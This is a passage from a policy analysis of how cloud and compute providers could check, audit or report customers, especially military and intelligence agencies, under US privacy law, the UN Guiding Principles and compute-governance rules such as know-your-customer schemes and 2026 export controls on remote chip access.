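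Companies therefore have to respond to problems they learn about but don't have to look for them, which gives a cautious company some reason to stay ignorant. The Act tries to counter this by letting companies investigate voluntarily and in good faith without automatically losing their protection. But it applies to services offered to customers in the EU, so it may not cover an army outside the EU that rents Dutch servers.

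### Looking and telling under US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American law on what a provider may do with stored messages and files. The act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, makes unauthorised access to stored communications a crime but exempts access that the provider authorises. It therefore does not prevent AWS from reading what is on its own machines, though a customer's contract may.

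The Act is much stricter about passing information on. A provider that serves the public may not disclose the contents of stored communications to anyone, or customer records to a government agency, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions for contents allow disclosure:

- with the customer's consent;
- where it is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property;
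- to a law enforcement agency, if the provider came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime;
- to a government body, if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it.

Suppose an engineer repairing the agency's database sees a transcript and a list of people to be killed. If the killings appeared to be criminal, the company could give the transcript to the police, because the engineer found it by accident. That exception would be hard to apply if the company had searched for the transcript deliberately. The emergency exception might apply in either case, but it allows disclosure only to government bodies, which the Act defines as American. Neither exception lets the company warn the people on the list or send the transcript to a journalist.

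Business records are easier to share because the Act restricts giving them to governments but not to private parties. A provider could therefore show an outside auditor an agency's bills without breaking this law. Before showing the auditor the recordings, the provider would be safest getting the agency's consent in the contract.

Officials can demand content under a separate section, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, but they generally need a warrant. That procedure is designed for investigating a known account, so it would not suit a regulator that wanted providers to monitor all their customers and report the suspicious ones.

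### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not restrict a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. If the company searches them mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. The search must then meet the same standard as a police search, which often requires a warrant.

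Lu explains that American courts have no single test for when a company's search counts as a government search. Several ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the authorities or serve its own interests. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company was performing a public function, or whether the two worked closely together.

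Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files, because no law required it to. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

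By the same reasoning, a provider that checks military accounts to enforce its own policy is probably acting lawfully. A law that ordered every provider to search customer content would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. It could also make criminals harder to prosecute, since a court might exclude evidence from a compulsory search that it would have admitted from a voluntary one.

If automated monitoring flags a file that no employee has seen, police who open it may learn more than the company did. Two federal appeals courts have held that such a search went beyond the company's own and violated the Fourth Amendment, while two others have allowed one. If a provider promises customers that no human will read their prompts, police in some states may therefore need a warrant to follow up on its alerts.

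Courts have differed on how a provider's terms of service affect users' privacy rights. One federal court found that a Microsoft OneDrive user had consented to a search by accepting terms that allowed it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that people kept their privacy rights in their email even though the provider had reserved a right of access. Lu notes that none of the three large cloud companies explicitly tells customers that it will monitor their content for law enforcement.

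### Lu's argument about encryption backdoors

Lu wrote in response to compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the large amounts of computing power it needs. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. A provider can measure how much computing power a customer buys, but the total doesn't show what the resulting model can do.

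Lu therefore argues that such rules could lead to backdoors. To judge a model's capabilities, a provider might have to examine the training data or the model itself, but many customers encrypt these or use confidential computing, so the provider cannot read them. If a government still required the assessment, it would in effect be ordering the provider to build a way around its own protections. That would expose every customer who relied on them, including those doing nothing suspicious.

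The dispute resembles one between Apple and the FBI in 2016. The FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an iPhone a gunman had used. Apple objected that the order violated the First Amendment, which prevents the government from forcing people to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court made a final ruling on the question.

Lu argues that compelled decryption would violate the Fourth Amendment because the provider would be searching private data on the government's behalf. Lu argues that it would also violate the First Amendment because writing the decryption code would be compelled speech. Courts have recognised that code can express ideas, and this code would contradict what the provider tells customers about privacy. Courts would then ask whether the order was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Lu thinks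 a general backdoor would fail this test, since only a small fraction of the exposed data would concern dangerous models, and a determined customer could encrypt its data separately or split a large project into smaller ones.

The privacy argument is stronger than the one about speech. A decryption tool inside a data centre communicates little, and governments often make companies change products in ways that contradict their advertising. If a firm could gain constitutional protection for a design by promising customers never to alter it, much ordinary safety regulation would be vulnerable to challenge. Lu replies that encryption code is expressive as well as functional, and that its function does not remove its protection. Courts have accepted this for researchers who publish encryption code, but publishing code differs considerably from a company modifying its servers.

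The argument also depends on what a rule requires providers to report. Lu accepts that governments can probably require customers' names, payment details and computing totals, because these are plain facts that the companies already collect. Asking a provider whether a model could be used maliciously is different, because the provider would have to give an opinion and might need to inspect private data to form one. By this standard, the 2024 proposal was partly defensible, because it required providers to report training they knew of but did not order them to search for more.

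### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

The main reply to Lu's privacy argument is the third-party doctrine, which holds that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Read broadly, the doctrine would mean that a customer who uploads an archive to Amazon has shared it with Amazon, so the government could obtain it without conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment.

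Lu argued in 2025 that the doctrine covers metering data but probably not encrypted content. On this view, encryption is like a lock on a briefcase, because it shows that the owner wants to keep others out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the police from translating it. Other commentators, whom Lu cites, replied that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can work out a well-made key by studying.

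The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since made this debate less important. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google records showing which phones were near the bank. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and the government argued that users had chosen to share this information by turning the service on. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the records was a search. The majority compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

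In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) find two questions in the decision: how sensitive the data is, and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. Customers store files in the cloud for their own use, which suggests that the files are protected whether or not they are encrypted. *Chatrie* therefore supports Lu's conclusion about content and makes the argument from encryption less necessary.

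Bills and usage totals still look unprotected, because a provider needs them for its own business. The detailed power readings that researchers have used to identify AI training are harder to classify. They are not content, but a provider does not need millisecond readings to bill a customer, and some hardware signals can be used to reconstruct text. If a regulator demanded these power readings from every data centre, a court might well treat them as more than billing records.

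Lower courts may also read *Chatrie* narrowly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts it with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Even where the Fourth Amendment applies, the government can search with a valid warrant. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid.

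These constitutional limits give little protection to the customers in the main military disputes. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", and in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign army with data in the Netherlands would have an even weaker claim. When the customer is the Pentagon, the government already owns the data. So constitutional law is a serious obstacle to requiring providers to search the files of American businesses and residents, but it cannot explain why a provider does not voluntarily check a foreign intelligence agency.

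### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Unlike the contracts, these voluntary standards concern people other than the contracting parties. Under the standards, a company's response to harm should depend on its involvement in that harm.

A company may cause harm itself, as when a provider's staff listen to private calls for amusement. It may contribute to harm done by a customer, such as by sending engineers to help design an unlawful interception system. Or its product may be directly linked to harm the company did not contribute to, as when an agency puts illegal recordings in ordinary rented storage. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help repair it. If its product is only linked to the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer to prevent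 or reduce the harm, but it need not provide the remedy.

A company can move between these categories over time. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that learns of abuses linked to its lending and takes no reasonable steps to address them could eventually count as contributing to them. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud provider that receives detailed allegations and keeps renewing the contract. What the provider knew or should have known would therefore matter, even if it never saw the customer's content.

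Under the Principles, a company should make continuing checks but need not examine every customer equally. A company with too many business relationships to examine them all should start with those that pose the greatest risk to people, taking account of the client's circumstances and the product involved. An intelligence agency that buys mass storage and translation during a war should be among the first to be examined. The company should also consult the people who might be harmed, who in this case are the people being recorded rather than the customer's managers.

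Under the Principles, a company that lacks enough influence should try to gain more, perhaps by acting with others, and consider ending the relationship if it cannot. It should also consider who would be harmed if it left. Withdrawing a translation tool from an interception unit is easier to justify than closing a government account that hospitals also rely on. By these standards, the reported Nimbus terms are a serious problem, because under them Google and Amazon gave up much of their influence before any allegation arose.

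The Principles do not require a provider to open customer content, and privacy is itself a human right. But a promise not to read content does not excuse a provider from checking invoices, emails, sales forecasts and public reports, or from questioning the customer directly.

### Whom the promises protect

The case for keeping privacy promises without exceptions is strongest for customers who have powerful enemies. A newspaper may store leaked documents in the cloud, and a dissident group may store the names of its members. A government could accuse the newspaper of receiving stolen secrets or the dissidents of terrorism, and supply a detailed file to support either charge. If a provider opened accounts whenever an accusation looked serious, it would have to decide which governments and campaigners to believe. It would sometimes get this wrong, and the group could not make its members' names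 secret again once someone had read them.

A privacy promise that a company waives case by case is also less reliable for everyone else. A hospital choosing a cloud provider cannot know what a future manager will treat as an exception. Technical access is even harder to limit, because a tool built to decrypt an intelligence agency's archive could also decrypt a clinic's records. Lu's objection to backdoors is sound on this point.

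But the same promise can protect a customer that is violating other people's privacy on an enormous scale. The people in an archive of intercepted conversations did not choose the provider, accept its terms or consent to being recorded. The privacy at stake is mainly theirs, not that of the agency storing the archive. A state has legitimate secrets, such as the identities of its spies, but it has no private life. It can also defend its interests through courts, police and soldiers, while the dissident relies on a contract with the provider.

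A rule that let providers inspect all government accounts would be far too broad. Governments hold their citizens' medical and tax records, so inspecting a state account can expose the people a privacy promise should protect. Cloud companies are also poor judges of a foreign state's surveillance law.

A provider could tell military and intelligence customers before they sign that certain services come with checks, and leave the terms for hospitals and newspapers as they are. This would break no promises, so the convincing objection to waiving promises case by case would not apply. AI companies already attach different retention rules to different models, and a customer who dislikes them can choose another product. Defining the group is difficult because an agency can buy through a contractor. The definition should therefore depend on the end user and the kind of work, and contractors should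 have to declare both.

### Between reading everything and reading nothing

The lightest check is certification. Once a year, a named official would sign a statement of what the system is for, where its data comes from and what legal authority covers it. Arms exporters use a similar document, the end-user certificate, in which a buyer declares who will use the weapons. An official can lie, and many would believe that a disputed programme was legal. Still, a signed statement gives an engineer who knows it is wrong a specific claim to dispute, and a false statement gives the provider a reason to suspend the service without having to prove what is in the files.

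An audit right would let the provider test the statement. AWS's right to request information is a start, but the parties could easily disagree about what is "reasonably requested". A clause for sensitive customers could list what they must produce, such as system designs, data sources, access rules and a summary of legal approvals. The provider would learn much more about purpose from these materials than from a sample of recordings, and most of the materials contain no private conversations.

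Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to inspection, but an independent auditor with a security clearance could partly overcome it. The auditor would examine the system on the customer's premises and tell the provider only whether the system complied with the agreed terms. Cloud companies already use outside auditors to assure customers that their data centres are secure. But an auditor whom the customer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the provider and customer should choose one jointly for a fixed term. The auditor would also need permission to report a refusal to cooperate, because otherwise silence could mean either that the customer had complied or that it had refused the auditor access.

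A provider should inspect content only as a last step, when it has a specific and credible allegation that it could not resolve by checking records and asking questions. An allegation that names the unit, the kind of data and the service is much easier to test than a claim that an army is misusing the cloud. The allegation should also come with some evidence that a person outside the dispute can assess. A foreign government's demand should not justify inspection merely because it is official.

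The inspector could check a random sample of the recordings. Suppose that 1% of the recordings in a very large archive break the agreed rules. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred recordings would therefore probably be enough to detect a programme of mass collection. If only one recording in a million broke the rules, a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none of them. The inspector would also need the relevant court orders to judge each recording.

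| Option | What the provider learns | Privacy cost | How a dishonest customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The customer's own account of purpose, data sources and legal authority | Very low | Lie, or describe the work vaguely |
| Contractual audit right | System designs, access rules and legal approvals | Low, if the documents leave out personal data | Withhold documents or cite secrecy law |
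| Independent auditor | Whether the system complies, and whether the customer cooperated | Moderate; a few cleared people see sensitive material | Show the auditor only part of the system |
| Inspection after a credible allegation | Whether a sample of content breaks the agreed rules | High for the people in the sample | Move or delete the data first, or keep the encryption key |

None of these options requires a backdoor. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can ask the customer to decrypt the sample for the inspector, and treat a refusal as a reason to withdraw services. Not every refusal is proof of guilt, but a provider can stop selling translation tools without such proof. The contract should also require the customer to preserve the data during an inquiry, so that the customer cannot move an archive away, as Unit 8200 reportedly did.

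The best arrangement for military and intelligence customers would be to require certification and an audit right from the start, use an independent auditor for the largest or most sensitive systems, and inspect only in response to credible allegations. Their advance consent would answer most of the contractual objections and satisfy the consent exception in the Stored Communications Act. Under the GDPR, the customer's instruction would also strengthen the provider's position, though it could not make an otherwise unlawful inspection lawful. Hospitals, newspapers and ordinary businesses would keep their present terms.

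Getting such customers to sign an audit clause would be much harder than drafting one. A provider that asks for an audit right may lose the contract to one that doesn't, much as Microsoft reportedly lost Nimbus.

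## Rules that would make compute providers identify and report customers

A law could require every provider to ask for an audit right, so that none would lose business by asking. Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed several rules under which cloud companies would check their customers and report some of them. Most concern who trains the most powerful AI models, or whether Chinese companies can rent American chips. They are a poor way to find out what an army does with its cloud account, which they were not written to do.

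### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Heim and colleagues compare the providers with banks, which watch for money laundering, and airlines, which check passengers' identities. Only a few companies can supply enough computing power to train the most advanced models, so a regulator could work through them. The proposal also covers firms that run data centres for their own AI work, so a technology company could not avoid the rules by calling its computing use internal.

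The paper describes four roles. The last column of the table applies them to an example the paper does not discuss, an intelligence agency's archive of intercepted phone calls.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 | Use against the phone-call archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against skilled state hackers | None; it would protect the archive too |
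| Record keeper | Keeps data on who customers are and how much computing they use | High; providers already do this | Shows the account holder and the size of the job |
| Verifier | Checks identities, the type of job and the amount of computing | Likely for large jobs; details of code and data are out of reach | Might confirm that an AI model is running, but not why |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one model | Could close the account once somebody had established a breach |

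Heim and colleagues thought a provider could tell from usage data whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much computation the customer had used. The simplest estimate of computation multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time rented and the share of top speed that such jobs usually reach. The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several.

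The paper recommends recording the rate of computation as well as the total. A developer could start training a model with one provider and finish with another, so that neither saw a total above the legal limit. The rate would still show that the customer had enough chips for a very large training run.

Providers would also ask large customers what they planned to do and compare the answers with their metered usage. This could expose a developer who claimed to be training several small models while training one large one, but not an agency that described its interception work as "call analysis", because its usage would fit that description.

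Some providers have also invested in the AI companies they would be checking, as Amazon has in Anthropic, and the paper acknowledges that such ties complicate oversight. A provider with a large defence contract would have a similar reason to interpret its customer's answers generously.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), describes the identity checks in more detail and bases them on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow. The checks would apply to anyone who rents enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the checks would have covered only a handful of customers. The government would review the threshold regularly as training became more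 efficient.

Providers bill by the chip-hour and could convert the bill into a number of operations. They would flag a customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold, for example. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

Before that point, the provider would collect and verify:

- the company's registration details, directors and board members;
- the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it;
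- a general description of what the computing power is for;
- where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

The provider would keep these records and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having strong links to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or ordering much more compute than the leading models require. The provider would also watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs that a customer was training a model after saying it would only run a finished one.

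Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips they could not buy. They opposed banning such rentals altogether, because a provider can meter a rented chip and switch it off at any time, whereas the United States loses control of a chip once it is exported. They preferred to bar blacklisted organisations from renting above the threshold and to use the checks to learn more about other customers.

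Egan and Heim concede that providers would find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose, and they expect providers to resist doing the checks. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim therefore suggest substantial fines and financial rewards for whistleblowers. In military cases, rewards might help more than identity checks, because an engineer on a surveillance project can know things that billing records don't show.

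### From customer checks to chip licences in the United States

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that these companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, initially defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

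In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined identification and reporting. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify all foreign customers and their beneficial owners, however little they rented, and report those customers' large training runs. The government could also have made providers restrict access for customers or whole countries with a record of malicious cyber activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the proposal gave the government no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

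Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. American cloud companies still have to obey sanctions and export controls, but as of December 2026 they seem to have no general federal duty to identify their customers or report what those customers train.

Officials had meanwhile turned to controlling the chips. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes the AI diffusion rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. BIS also added a control on the weights of some advanced models and made it easier for approved data-centre operators to buy chips. The rule would have affected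 cloud customers indirectly, by determining which data centres could get the chips.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It issued guidance on cloud access the same day. BIS warned that a company supplying chips to a foreign data centre might need a licence if it knew that the data centre would use them to train AI models for customers based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also listed warning signs and recommended checks on data-centre customers. Of all these American measures, the guidance came closest to addressing military purpose, but it covered only training and only certain countries.

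In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China. But that month the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips rented over a network. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips in China or Macau.

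Two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This could matter because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers. But the bill would not require providers to look for misuse, and it is aimed at countries such as China. None of these three bills appears to have become law.

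### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The most important American rule now in force took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comment period ends, in this case on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

The rule narrows a long-standing exemption. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally have bought them.

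The new rule still regulates the movement of chips, but the need for a licence now depends partly on who rents them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

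"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that work as one system. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

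The new limit is much lower than the threshold in Biden's order. Heim and colleagues estimated that performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s running at 34% of top speed. At the chip's advertised 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough, which is still 50 times the new limit.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. American export law treats a supplier as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided finding out. A similar standard for acceptable-use policies would make it much harder for a cloud company to defend itself by saying it hadn't looked.

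But the rule does not require anyone to find out what the customer is doing. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese defence contractor would face the same threshold. Israel is not under a US arms embargo, so the rule would not have covered Unit 8200's use of Azure. It also does not cover the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU regulates large AI models through their developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act does not require cloud companies to verify their customers or report their training runs, though a cloud company's usage records could help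 check a developer's figures.

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Governments cannot fill the gap by imposing a general duty to monitor stored files, because the Digital Services Act forbids it.

Sanctions on Russia are a partial exception. In October 2025 the EU banned the sale of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government. Providers have to know who their customers are to obey such a ban, but like the American rule, it applies based on who the customer is, not how they use the service.

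### Known ministries and hidden customers

Identity checks would have added little in the main military disputes, because the providers already knew which government they were selling to. A ministry has no beneficial owner to uncover, and it could describe its purpose in terms as vague as "storage and translation".

Reporting these customers to a government would also achieve less than reporting a suspicious start-up, so reports on military use would need an independent recipient. The American government is Israel's ally and main arms supplier, and has shown little interest in restricting how Israel uses American technology. When the Pentagon is the customer, the supplier would be reporting one department of the American government to another.

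The checks are more useful when a military works through a contractor, as the drone-footage complaint against Google alleges one did. A duty to name the end user would reveal the relationship at the start, or at least put a false answer on record. Egan and Heim's question about subletting would partly serve this purpose, but only for customers near the training threshold.

Resellers and shell companies weaken the checks. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. If the suspicion is correct, a check on the buyer alone would have found only a Singaporean company. To find the Chinese companies, the chips' supplier would also have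 had to check Megaspeed's customers. The new rule requires this, but each additional intermediary makes the result less reliable.

Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners would make shell companies easier to detect. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register. Compute providers can still ask for the owners' names, but they have lost one way to check what American companies tell them.

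### Why training thresholds miss surveillance

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one of its internal numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore needs

2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

This is about a seven-hundredth of 10²⁶. At 200 tokens a minute, a trillion tokens is more than 80 million hours of conversation. The table compares several jobs for the same model with the thresholds. It includes the 350-million-hour archive from the earlier example and the goal of "a million calls an hour" that sources attributed to Unit 8200, assuming ten-minute calls.

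| Job or threshold | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1/700 |
| Reading transcripts of the whole archive once | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1/170 |
| Reading a million calls an hour for a year | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/40 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1/10 |
| Training GPT-4, by outside estimates | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/5 |
| US reporting threshold of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 1 |

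At a million calls an hour, the agency would take about 40 years to reach the American threshold. Transcribing the audio would add to the total, but speech models are usually much smaller. Writing long summaries would add more. An agency that only searched the transcripts for names would need far less computing.

The limit in the November 2026 rule is low enough to affect many more customers, but it might still miss this work. About 225 H100s running at 34% of top speed could read the whole archive in 90 days, and the rule allows 760.

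An agency could also divide the work among providers more easily than a developer could. Training a large model across unconnected data centres is very slow because the chips have to keep exchanging results, whereas each phone call can be transcribed and summarised separately. Ten providers could each handle a tenth of the calls without their machines communicating, and each would see only a modest-sized customer. Providers could compare their records, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict how much competitors share.

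A threshold low enough to catch the archive would also catch the outsourcing company with the same volume of calls, along with many banks, search firms and hospitals. The provider would then have to ask all of them what they use the computing for, and the amount of computing would no longer narrow the search much.

### The proposers' reply

The researchers never claimed that their schemes would detect surveillance. Egan and Heim wrote that their paper dealt mainly with the development of AI systems and left the computing used to run them for later work. *Governing Through the Cloud* concentrates on the most advanced models and excludes services that give customers access to a ready-made model, so its scope would not have covered the translation and GPT-4 services that the Israeli military bought on Azure. The objection is therefore fair only against people who present these schemes as a check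 on military customers.

Computing power is a sensible measure for the purpose of these rules, because a developer needs a great deal of it to train a leading model, and that model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. The harm in a surveillance programme depends much more on whose data goes in and what officials do with the results than on computing power.

Heim and colleagues suggest that later rules for running models could cover other factors, such as the use of voice recordings or images, the scale of the deployment and the model's ability to act without close supervision. Such rules would fit the phone-call archive better. A provider would not need to count operations to see that an intelligence agency was buying a transcription tool, and a rule could require it to ask questions at that point, whatever the size of the bill.

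### Cost, privacy and the risk that customers leave

Banking shows how expensive customer checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that their own scheme would affect very few customers, most of whom already negotiate with a sales team. That argument does not apply to the January 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer. Critics of that proposal, including a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, said broad identity checks would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American providers' competitiveness.

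The researchers' schemes intrude fairly little on privacy. They rely on identity documents and usage data, and most of the customers would be companies, which have fewer privacy rights than individuals. A version designed for military use would require providers to ask government agencies about data sources and legal authority. Providers could do this without reading any content, but a legal duty to inspect content would raise the constitutional objections that Lu describes.

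Strict rules may also drive customers to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim want governments to agree on common standards, as they have for banks, and suggest that the United States could, if necessary, withhold chips from countries that refuse. This threat is strongest against someone who needs tens of thousands of the newest chips. The 225 chips in the example would cost only about $7 million at $30,000 each, a typical estimate when the H100 was new, and most intelligence agencies could afford that.

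However, agencies rent more than chips. Unit 8200 also relied on Azure for storage and analysis tools. An agency that moved everything to its own buildings would also have to buy storage, hire engineers and maintain the system. Some would do so to avoid answering questions, but others would probably answer them, especially if all the main providers had to ask.
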